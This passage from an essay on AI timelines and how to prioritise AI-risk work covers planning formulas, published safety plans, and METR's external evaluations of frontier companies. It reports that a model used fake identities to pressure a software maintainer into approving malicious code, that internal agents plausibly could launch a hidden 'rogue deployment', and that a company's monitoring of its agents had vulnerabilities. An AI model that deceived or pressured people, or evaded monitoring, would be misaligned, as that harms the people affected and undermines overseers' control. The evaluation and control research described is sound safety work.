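On Taylor's estimates the future is worth about 29 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. MacAskill is much more pessimistic about the third hurdle, and gets 4.4 per cent for 2027 and 6.8 per cent for 2035, a difference of 54 per cent. Both rate 2045 well below 2035, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 14 per cent, but the four estimates multiply to 16.)

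They derive a break-even rule from this. The future is worth roughly 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, so a person has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 30 to 50 per cent more there. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. If they also think the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, the required cut doubles.

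The rule is sound, but the number in it is unreliable. Nearly all the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth hurdles, which are the hardest to estimate. If each author had given those two the same chance in 2027 as in 2035, the advantage would shrink to about 4 per cent for Taylor and 6 per cent for MacAskill. Taylor calls the figures for these hurdles "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the fourth. They also admit that the 2027 scenario might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day.

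Even if the objection fully applies, it does not overturn Levin's result. Suppose Levin's multiplier of 3 measures only how much risk people can remove, and so must be discounted because an early success is worth less. Dividing it by 1.5 leaves a multiplier of 2, and the period before 2029 still gets 34 per cent of the weight, more than twice its unadjusted 15 per cent.

Forethought does not advise everyone to aim at 2035. Talent would be scarcer than money in a short timeline, so researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once plausibly meet the break-even condition, but funders probably do not. Funders' resources can also grow with more time. MacAskill and Taylor put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which provides much of this funding, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. From 2027 to 2035, that would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6.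 A slower transition might also include a period when funders could pay for large numbers of controllable AI researchers about as good as human ones.

Which timelines to plan for also depends on the kind of problem. Some work aims to improve the future if AI does not take over, for instance by making it harder to use AI to stage a coup. This work matters only if AI takeover is avoided, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely on long timelines. They tentatively advise people who do this work to plan for dates such as 2045. One consideration favoring short timelines is that many people in AI safety work at or with the leading companies today, and they would probably have less influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

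### Planning across the whole range

In early 2026 Toby Ord rejected the choice between short and long timelines, arguing that experts disagree so much that everyone should have "broad timelines", a distribution spread over decades. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, and the middle 80 per cent of the distribution ran from 3 to 100 years away. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

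Even people known for short timelines often have broad probability distributions. Ord took one of Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AI will be as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and divided it by US presidential term. The forecast gave a 28 per cent chance for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

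Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to use uncertainty as an excuse to assume whichever date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until events are under way and only crude responses remain.

This supports preparing for early AI, and Ord thinks governments should do more of that. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more. His example is a book, which needs about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to matter. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have had without that risk. Starting a research field or an organisation can also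 have an effect many times larger than the effort put in. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It has since grown to more than 10,000 members.

However, the discount for a slow project depends heavily on the forecast. The combined forecast above gives a 52 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. This milestone comes before Ord's, but a planner who expects Ord's to follow quickly would have to cut the value of a five-year book by more than half. The book might still be the best choice for someone who writes unusually well. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

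If AI takes until 2035, the world will also have changed in ways that are hard to plan for. Other companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and widespread unemployment might have made voters far more willing to restrict AI. Ord concludes that people who plan for long timelines should favour work that doesn't rely on present companies and politicians. Greenblatt sees the same uncertainty as a reason to concentrate on the near term, where plans can be specific.

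Greenblatt's main reply to Ord is that work aimed at short timelines carries over fairly well to longer ones, and better than long-timeline work carries over to short ones. Suppose a short-timeline project keeps 60 per cent of its value if AI comes late, while a long-timeline project keeps 10 per cent of its value if AI comes early. With a 30 per cent chance of early AI, the first is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the second 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. They are nearly equal, even though early AI is much less likely and the calculation leaves out leverage.

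The reply is convincing for work such as testing models, because a team that learns to examine a company's systems in 2027 will still have its skills and contacts in 2032. It is weaker for projects that compound or whose steps must happen in order. A funder cannot make up for ten missing years of training researchers by spending ten times as much in the last one. Some short-timeline measures also do harm if AI comes late, and those are the ones that have troubled people who influence policy.

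### Bets that pay only if time is short

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the problem in March 2025. Until then, Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?*, had publicly supported only measures that would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. They were outside testing of AI systems, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. Clark called these "no regret" actions, and thought they would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. (People who want to slow AI down would dispute the label for chips and electricity, which help companies to build it faster.)

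Clark listed three stronger measures and what each would cost if the alarm proved false:

- **Extreme security.** An AI company could greatly reduce the danger from hackers and disloyal staff, but the precautions would make work there miserable and slow research down. After a few years without a disaster, companies might abandon them and be reluctant to try again.
- **Compulsory testing before release.** Governments could require outside testers to examine each model. This would add delay and expense, and Clark saw the angry debate over California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 as a preview of the opposition it could provoke.
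- **Dramatic warnings.** Experts could demonstrate a specific misuse of AI to make politicians act. If the harm then failed to appear, politicians might ignore the next warning. A demonstration could also give someone the idea, however much time is left.

Such a bet is worth making when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the chance that time is short, *B* is the benefit if it is short and *L* is the loss if it is long. At a 30 per cent chance, the benefit must be more than 2.3 times the loss, and at 10 per cent, more than 9 times. The loss includes damage to later efforts, and on Greenblatt's figures 60 per cent of decision importance falls after 2032. Either ratio may therefore be harder to reach than it seems, even for a measure that might prevent a catastrophe.

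Lost credibility is the harm that safety advocates can do most to limit. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes quietly, because the press reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. Advocates can reduce this risk by giving a range of dates with probabilities, and by arguing that precautions are justified because early AI is possible. If a flood has a 20 per cent chance of happening, a town is right to prepare for it even if it doesn't come.

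Google DeepMind's "anytime" measures, which a developer can add quickly when needed, avoid part of the dilemma but involve a trade-off. Shah and colleagues prefer experimental methods that are imperfect but usable sooner to research that might eventually give strong theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. The developer does the research now but doesn't have to accept the inconvenience of using the measure until its models become dangerous enough. Governments could similarly draft a testing law early and have it take effect once models pass a set threshold.

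This preparation depends on companies continuing to build AI roughly as they do today, by applying large amounts of computing power to learning and search. If progress on this kind of AI stalls, the safety work will have been partly wasted, but the danger will have receded too. If a quite different kind of AI replaces it, Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their approach from the beginning. "Anytime" measures are therefore strongest on short timelines and become less reliable as the years pass. The "anytime" approach also helps little with measures that are slow by nature, such as international inspections, because inspectors must be trained before they can be kept ready.

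In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that people worry too much about timelines. A strong measure should not depend on every small change in the forecasts, the essay argues, and one that does is probably too delicate to be worth working on. This is a fair criticism of anyone who changes plans with each new chart. The essay favors an indefinite pause in frontier development until it is safe to proceed. But if the danger is distant, a pause would also delay whatever good AI would have done, so its supporters still have to say how likely and how near they think the danger is.

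### If institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the assumption behind most of these calculations that the decisive events follow soon after AI reaches some level of ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out the view behind it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how capable AI becomes.

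Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups for seeing only part of the problem. Many AI company leaders talk as if superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, which is why they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain their alternative. An enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

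Narayanan and Kapoor had made an earlier version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. They expected the use of AI in fields where mistakes can kill to lag decades behind its invention. One of their examples was a tool for predicting sepsis that performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

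Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on training AI to behave well or on keeping it out of the wrong hands. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They call resilience the most neglected defence today. It helps even if no one knows which company will build a dangerous model, or when. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker used a stolen frontier model, a free one or no AI at all.

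They also take automated AI research seriously enough to test for it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by frontier AI agents. This is consistent with METR's finding that models designed useless evaluations.

The argument that institutions will slow AI's effects is strongest for its benefits. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a water company needs nobody's approval. An AI company that automates its own research also faces fewer outside obstacles than a hospital, since it can change its working methods without a regulator's consent. Institutions might therefore delay most of the benefits without delaying some of the worst dangers.

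Safety-critical industries can also adopt AI quickly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. This is evidence against a decades-long delay, but it strengthens the case for resilience, because more essential services now depend on systems that can fail or be attacked.

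A planner can include this view in Levin's calculation by shifting decision importance to later periods. If the four shares are 5, 15, 20 and 60 per cent, the period before 2029 gets a weight of 21 per cent with Levin's multipliers and 9 per cent with the milder ones. So even someone who expects institutions to set the pace has reason to do some work for the short timeline, and some resilience work is quick. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which operators can begin now. Reforming how a country tests medicines or regulates its power grid takes years, so a planner who wants those reforms in place by the mid-2030s also has to start early.

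## Comparing measures by lead time, effect and chance of adoption

A planner who has weighted the scenarios still has to choose between measures. Measures against the same danger can differ in how long they take, who has to agree to them and how much they would help. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* discounts research done outside AI companies by the chance that a company will use it, and suggests judging that chance by whether employees would share the work on Slack. A similar discount works for laws, security projects and treaties if the planner also allows for how long each would take.

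### Five estimates and a formula

For each measure, the planner estimates:

- its lead time
- the chance that the people who must adopt it will do so
- its effect once in force
- how many people already work on it
- which other measures it needs

Lead time, adoption and effect go into a formula:

value = sum over all scenarios of (scenario weight × chance of being in force in time × effect)

The scenario weights come from the forecast. Levin's multipliers estimate in general how much more a given effort achieves in early scenarios. A planner who estimates what a particular measure would do in each scenario has already counted most of that advantage, and would count it twice by also using the multipliers. That planner should weight each scenario by its probability, adjusted only for things that affect all measures alike, such as how good the future would be if the danger passed.

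A measure's chance of being in force in time depends on both adoption and lead time. If a company has a 50 per cent chance of admitting an outside team, and the team would then have a 70 per cent chance of being ready before the decisions it hopes to affect, the combined chance is 35 per cent. The planner needs a separate estimate for each scenario, because willingness to act often rises as time runs out. For example, officials may be most willing to act just after a frightening incident, when it is too late to complete a slow measure.

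The planner can express effect in any unit that suits all the measures, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk removed. A measure's effect can also be negative. For example, some federal bills would have the US government license outside evaluators of AI systems. The LessWrong writer ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, reports hearing of draft conditions that would admit only for-profit organisations, or would stop evaluators from hiring people who had recently left a frontier AI company. Such conditions could exclude the evaluator METR, so a law meant to increase scrutiny might leave fewer competent people doing it.

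Suppose a planner is considering a rule that makes AI companies report how much of their research AI does.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance in force in time | Effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research by the end of 2027 | 30% | 10% | 4 points | 0.12 |
| Later | 70% | 50% | 2 points | 0.70 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.82 |

The rule would do twice as much good in the early scenario, but 85 per cent of its value comes from the later one because it would rarely be ready in time for the early one. If having a complete draft ready raised the chance of adoption in the early scenario from 10 to 40 per cent, the rule's total value would rise to 1.18. Making the rule a quarter more effective in both scenarios would raise the total only to about 1.0, so preparing this rule sooner would add more value than improving it.

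Such a result isn't accurate to two decimal places, but the calculation is useful because it requires the planner to write down guesses that would otherwise stay hidden, and shows which of them the answer depends on. Hobbhahn wanted someone to do this kind of exercise for an AI company's safety plan, starting from a fixed safety budget and an assumed level of risk, and thought that even basic guesses would be informative.

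### What one more person adds

The formula gives the value of the whole measure, but a funder or researcher needs to know how much their own contribution would add. That amount usually shrinks as more people join, so it depends on how many already work on the measure, and figures on this are scarce. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on reducing AI risk, while more than 100,000 work to speed AI up. Todd counts only tens of people worldwide working on the problems that would follow a successful transition, such as how to treat digital minds or govern space.

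Ten more people would make a big difference to a field of thirty but little difference to a field of a thousand. However, a field can be small because nobody who could use its ideas is interested, and then the low chance of adoption cancels the advantage. Extra help also doesn't always bring diminishing returns. For example, a bill that is two votes short may gain more from the next lobbyist than it did from the first.

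The value of one measure can depend on whether another is in place. Todd thinks a slowdown won't be practical unless the parties can verify that everyone is observing it. If an agreement has a 30 per cent chance of coming into force, and verification would be ready in 40 per cent of those cases, the formula should use the 12 per cent chance of having both. The planner should value the agreement and verification together, since giving each the full value of the pair would count the same benefit twice, and then ask which one is holding the other back.

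Measures can also overlap. Two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but if both miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Hobbhahn says this is a weakness of his plan, which mostly combines different safeguards, and would like experiments that measure how often the safeguards fail together.

### Three published lists

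Hobbhahn, Todd and Jurkovic have each published priorities for reducing AI risk. None used the formula, but they made widely different assumptions about its terms.

| | Hobbhahn, January 2025 | Todd, 2026 | Jurkovic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Until about 2027 | No fixed date, but before AI speeds up its own development | 6 to 12 months |
| Governments | No major new laws or treaties | More willing as AI grows more powerful and less popular | California might act soon, Washington after a major incident |
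| Delay companies will accept | Three months at most | No fixed limit | Possibly a pause, under pressure |
| Put first | Secure weights and a trustworthy first research AI | Eleven measures that help on many views | Persuading companies, then California, then Washington; outside assessments |

Hobbhahn, a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, set out the minimum an AI company must achieve. He wants its security to reach at least SL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels, by the time AI can replace a top researcher. He also wants assurance that the first AI to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, is not secretly working against the people who use it, or could not succeed if it were. This matters because they will probably use that AI to make later systems safe. To get that assurance, the company would monitor its models' reasoning and actions and limit what a deceptive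 model could achieve.

Evaluations support both parts of this plan by testing whether the monitoring and the limits work. Hobbhahn guesses that building the evaluations takes at least as much effort as devising the safeguards. He gives lower priority to basic alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. With two or three years left, he considers it too risky to bet on working out the fundamentals first. The culture of caution he would like to see in companies probably exists only in armed forces today. He doubts that a company could develop it in time, so he suggests planning for staff whose judgement the company cannot rely on.

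Todd begins from the fact that informed people disagree. Some want an indefinite international pause and others want the United States to race ahead of China. Todd therefore looks for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, according to many of these views, and then for those that are most neglected relative to what they could achieve. The eleven that result cover:

- faster research on alignment and control
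- outside testing and the tracking of computing power
- red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch
- preparation for an international slowdown
- a balance of power between companies and countries
- security at AI companies
- defences against engineered pandemics
- preparation for the problems that follow AGI
- readiness to use AI itself for all this work
- public understanding and training
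- research to improve the list

A measure that passes this test has some value in every scenario. Better air filters and protective equipment would limit ordinary respiratory disease even if nobody ever used AI to design a virus. But the test favours preparing for contested steps over taking them. Todd wants people to work out now how a slowdown would operate, so that a plan is ready when there is political will. A planner who expects the decisive events in 2027 would want somebody to begin the slowdown itself, but the test tends to exclude such contested steps. Todd also doesn't estimate what each measure would achieve, so a funder with one grant to make has to do so.

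Jurkovic expects to have the least time, with a median date for superintelligence of early 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. If the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, Jurkovic thinks that in many cases only a pause or aggressive pacing, begun within 6 to 12 months, would prevent catastrophe. Jurkovic therefore recommends that people without technical training try to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily, or lobby California for a law or executive order. Jurkovic would add lobbying Washington if, within six months, there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

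Jurkovic thinks outside technical staff should mainly measure how fast AI is progressing, how much research it does and how companies divide their computing power. They should also work inside companies to investigate incidents and look for signs that models are hiding abilities or escaping control. Some researchers should keep working on alignment in case nobody can slow development down.

The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Todd is concerned with pandemics and concentrated power as well as loss of control. Hobbhahn was describing what a company should do, while Jurkovic was advising many people who work outside such companies. Much of the remaining difference comes from two assumptions.

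### How much delay companies will accept

A three-month limit on delay rules out nearly every measure that works by buying time. A planner who accepts that limit has to make AI safe while development continues at close to full speed, which leads naturally to Hobbhahn's emphasis on security, monitoring and control. Jurkovic thinks efforts to make AI safe at that speed may well fail, and so gives most weight to delay. If companies will refuse to pause for more than three months, Jurkovic's campaign to persuade them has almost no chance of success, and so almost no value, however much good a longer pause would do. If they would accept a year's pause, some of the basic research that Hobbhahn ranks lower might be finished in time.

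This reflects a disagreement about effect. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. A reader of Hobbhahn's post was more hopeful about the earlier stage, arguing that if a model's written reasoning stays readable and accurate, monitoring it would very likely be enough to stop the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully. What happens afterwards would remain uncertain. The reader also objected to the claim that leaving out any essential part of the plan would very likely end in catastrophe, because a measure can reduce risk without being indispensable. Hobbhahn accepted the correction and said the risk would be higher than humanity should take.

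A planner who shares the reader's view should expect a lot from monitoring and less from a pause, while one who agrees with Mowshowitz should be willing to work on a pause even if it is unlikely to be adopted. Suppose a pause would reduce risk by 20 percentage points and a set of safeguards would reduce it by 4. If companies have an 80 per cent chance of adopting the safeguards, the expected reduction is 3.2 points, so a pause is the better aim if its chance of adoption is above 16 per cent.

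A halt by one company alone has a poor chance of adoption, at least at Anthropic, but some slowing may be possible. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article reporting that some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models now, even without a guarantee that rivals would do the same. According to the article, Dario Amodei rejected the idea and said Anthropic could pace itself without serious damage to itself.

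A joint slowdown differs from a unilateral one because a company that won't stop alone may stop if its competitors do. If four companies each had an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing, there would be only a 24 per cent chance that all four would agree. In practice their decisions are linked, since each agreement makes the next more likely and a firm refusal by one company can end the talks.

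Delay is only one of the burdens a safety plan can place on a company. Hobbhahn would like companies to accept costs up to twice as high in ordinary uses, and up to five times as high in high-stakes ones, if that keeps a model's reasoning understandable. He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse this too. An estimate of a measure's chance of adoption therefore has to account for money, staff time and inconvenience as well as delay.

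### Whether to plan on government action

Two commenters objected that Hobbhahn's list gives too little attention to governments. Akash thought the plan's assumption that governments will not react in time was reasonable, but noted that it leaves out much of the work that might make the US government more likely to get involved, or to do something useful if it did. The other commenter called governments "a really important lever" and argued that a plan without them misses many opportunities. This commenter thought relations between countries could become dangerous as AI transforms their economies and armies, and saw no good way out without governments.

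Akash sketched a government-centred plan. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials. Advocates would choose the people best placed to explain the risks to senior policymakers, and have them practise answering objections. Others would prepare for emergencies, design ways to verify compliance with regulation, and work out what trailing companies should do if one company pulled far ahead. Akash wouldn't predict that the US government would act, but thought the uncertainty was large. Many people had not foreseen how much more interested in AI the government would become after ChatGPT appeared, and it had moved fast on other threats after a shock, most obviously with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

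Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see the idea worked out in more detail, and he offered no rebuttal. He explained that writing his own post had helped him set priorities, and that a similar piece with governance as the main lever might do the same for policy work. His three-month plan should therefore be read as advice for one case, not as a forecast that governments will stay out.

The plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* already depends partly on government. Its default scenario has one or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the United States, which the US government and military help protect from physical and digital attack. One reader argued that SL4 would not stop the most capable states if they made theft a top priority, and that companies would probably need heavy government investment to go further. A planner who assumes no government help therefore has to lower the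 estimates for security as well as for laws and treaties.

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* made nearly the opposite assumption. In its scenario, the US government realises that AI will decide national power and locks down the companies in late 2026, with oversight bordering on nationalisation. The essay advised researchers to stay out of debt and limit unnecessary foreign contacts so that they could get a security clearance. By early December 2026 there had been no lockdown on that scale, although the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed how quickly the executive branch can act against one company. Jurkovic now prioritises an approach that needs no government involvement. The shorter time explains some of that change, but Jurkovic's priorities also changed as expectations of government changed.

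Hashim and colleagues think it is a mistake to give up on policy. They consider federal legislation within a few months unlikely but put the odds "far from zero", and they would not rely on the present executive branch, which is fast but capricious. They see the most promise in the states, now that a report commissioned by California's governor has proposed powers to limit self-improving AI. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people in the San Francisco area underestimate how fast Congress can move and calls it "a terrible plan" to depend on persuading AI companies to pace themselves.

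The lawmakers who led the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety are less confident in legislation. In the September letter from the New York State Assembly, they asked the companies for a joint pacing framework and wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. They are well placed to judge the limits of such laws, having passed them. The choice between companies and governments is also partly false, since companies may agree to slow down more readily when the people asking can write the next law.

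The formula can use a probability of government action instead of a yes or no. Suppose a planner estimates a 25 per cent chance of a major AI incident within six months, a 40 per cent chance that a useful federal law follows in time if an incident occurs, and a 4 per cent chance of such a law if none does. The overall chance of a useful law is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 4, or 13 per cent. If having a carefully written bill ready raised the chance after an incident from 40 to 60 per cent, the overall chance would be 18 per cent.

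This is the strongest case for working on federal policy before an incident. The Patriot Act took about six weeks, which is too little time to design a good law from nothing. ethanelasky wants something ambitious ready for such a moment and thinks the wording of the bills now before Congress can still be influenced, because few voters follow them and the parties have not yet settled on sides. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* had similarly warned that, without a prepared plan, people who lack the relevant expertise would write one in a hurry.

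A planner who is unsure what companies and governments will do can look for measures that are useful whether or not AI development slows. Outside assessment is one such measure. If companies continue at full speed, assessors can find out whether the safeguards work. If companies or officials decide to slow development, they will need the measurements of progress and computing power that Jurkovic recommends. The main uncertainty is adoption, because companies can decide how much outsiders see unless a law compels them to give access. Jurkovic therefore asks people inside the companies to give assessors as much access and staff time as they need.

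## Testing models and companies, and acting on the results

Access to an AI company is of little use unless assessors know what to look for and what should happen if they find it. They begin by naming a harm precisely enough to test for it. For example, "AI might do so much of a company's research that the staff can no longer follow it" is more useful than "AI might get out of hand", because it points to particular skills they can test, such as running experiments and telling good ideas from bad ones.

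### From a feared harm to a result

The assessors then choose tasks that represent those skills. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the tasks included doing open-ended research and writing a report, a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun (a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible), and a test of reasoning about concepts. Each task is narrower than the harm. The speedrun, for example, is timed and has a fixed goal, whereas a research team has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Using several tasks with different weaknesses helps, as long as the assessors also say which parts of the harm no task covers.

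A low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out what a capable model can do, so they give it suitable tools, more time and many attempts, and may train it further on similar problems. Repeated attempts matter most where someone can check the answers. A model that solves a problem on 10 per cent of attempts has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Testers who can see the model's written reasoning, as METR could with Mythos 5.1, can also better judge whether the model lacked the ability, misread the instructions or held back.

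Outside testers rarely have an AI company's budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their AIs with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. If that is even approximately right, an outside test can badly understate what a model does for its developer.

Next, the assessors compare the model with people, because a score of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how a competent person would score. The comparison depends on which people they choose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee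 does in a day.

Another approach is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. This is getting harder because many people no longer want to work without it. In a February update on its experiments, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 per cent of the software developers taking part were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment was therefore missing tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR thought its estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

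Asking staff how much AI helps them is cheaper but tends to mislead in the other direction. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. If an engineer uses AI to build five charts that nobody would otherwise have wanted, the engineer makes those charts much faster, but the company gains very little.

The last step is to report how uncertain the result is. If a model solves 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could easily be from about 28 to 72 per cent. With 100 successes in 200 tasks, the range narrows to about 43 to 57 per cent. Adding tasks does not reduce the uncertainty about how well the tasks represent the harm, which is often larger.

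### Models, their behaviour and the companies that run them

These steps test capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. A behavioural test looks at what the model tends to do when it has an opportunity to deceive, cheat or break a rule. Bot Mutiny reports an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, during one of the institute's tests Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who turned out to be a real person, into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident shows that realistic tests must themselves be contained.

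Behavioural tests also need many runs, because rare misbehaviour can still be dangerous. A model that behaves well in all 300 runs of a test could still have a true misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 runs about one time in twenty. At that rate, a company whose agents do 100,000 jobs a day would have misbehaviour in about 1,000 of them.

Whether those 1,000 jobs do any damage depends on what the company's agents can reach, whether anyone monitors them, and how quickly staff can stop them. Assessors therefore also study companies as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that AI agents inside the companies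 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Testing a single model could not have supported that conclusion, because it depends partly on how well each company monitors its agents.

In a narrower exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

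| Assessment in 2026 | Time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | 10 working days of access to the model | A few of METR's own tests, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 3 weeks | An exercise inside the company |
| Risks from internal agents at four companies | A 1-month assessment window, with publication about 9 weeks later | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information |
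| Speed of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Internal data, forecasts, staff polls and about 15 interviews |

The study of Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. A funder could easily pay for ten such studies, but it would be harder to find ten teams able to do them or ten companies willing to admit them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and says they should hold no equity in the company they study. But people with the expertise often got it at a frontier company, where equity is a normal part of the pay.

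In the same October statement, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Permanent evaluators would need less time to start later studies, because they would not have to negotiate from scratch or relearn where the company keeps its data.

### What METR found at Anthropic

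AP (2026), summarizing METR's November study, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can examine only some of the evidence for that figure.

Anthropic showed METR data on each main stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the study does not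 answer one of the questions that matter most to people who want companies to spend more on safety.

The central public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Analysts can therefore compare old and new models even if the old models' tests have since become too easy. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

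That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or from the assumptions used to combine many test results into one index. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

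Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could believe that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. METR also included unreleased models, dating each by the day most employees could use it, and these extra data points make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. Testing public models could not have supplied them, which makes them the study's best argument for high-access assessment.

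METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures forecasters used that figure when they revised their dates.

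In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

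In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. At first sight it also seems to contradict a doubling of progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures could fit together. The argument has three steps:

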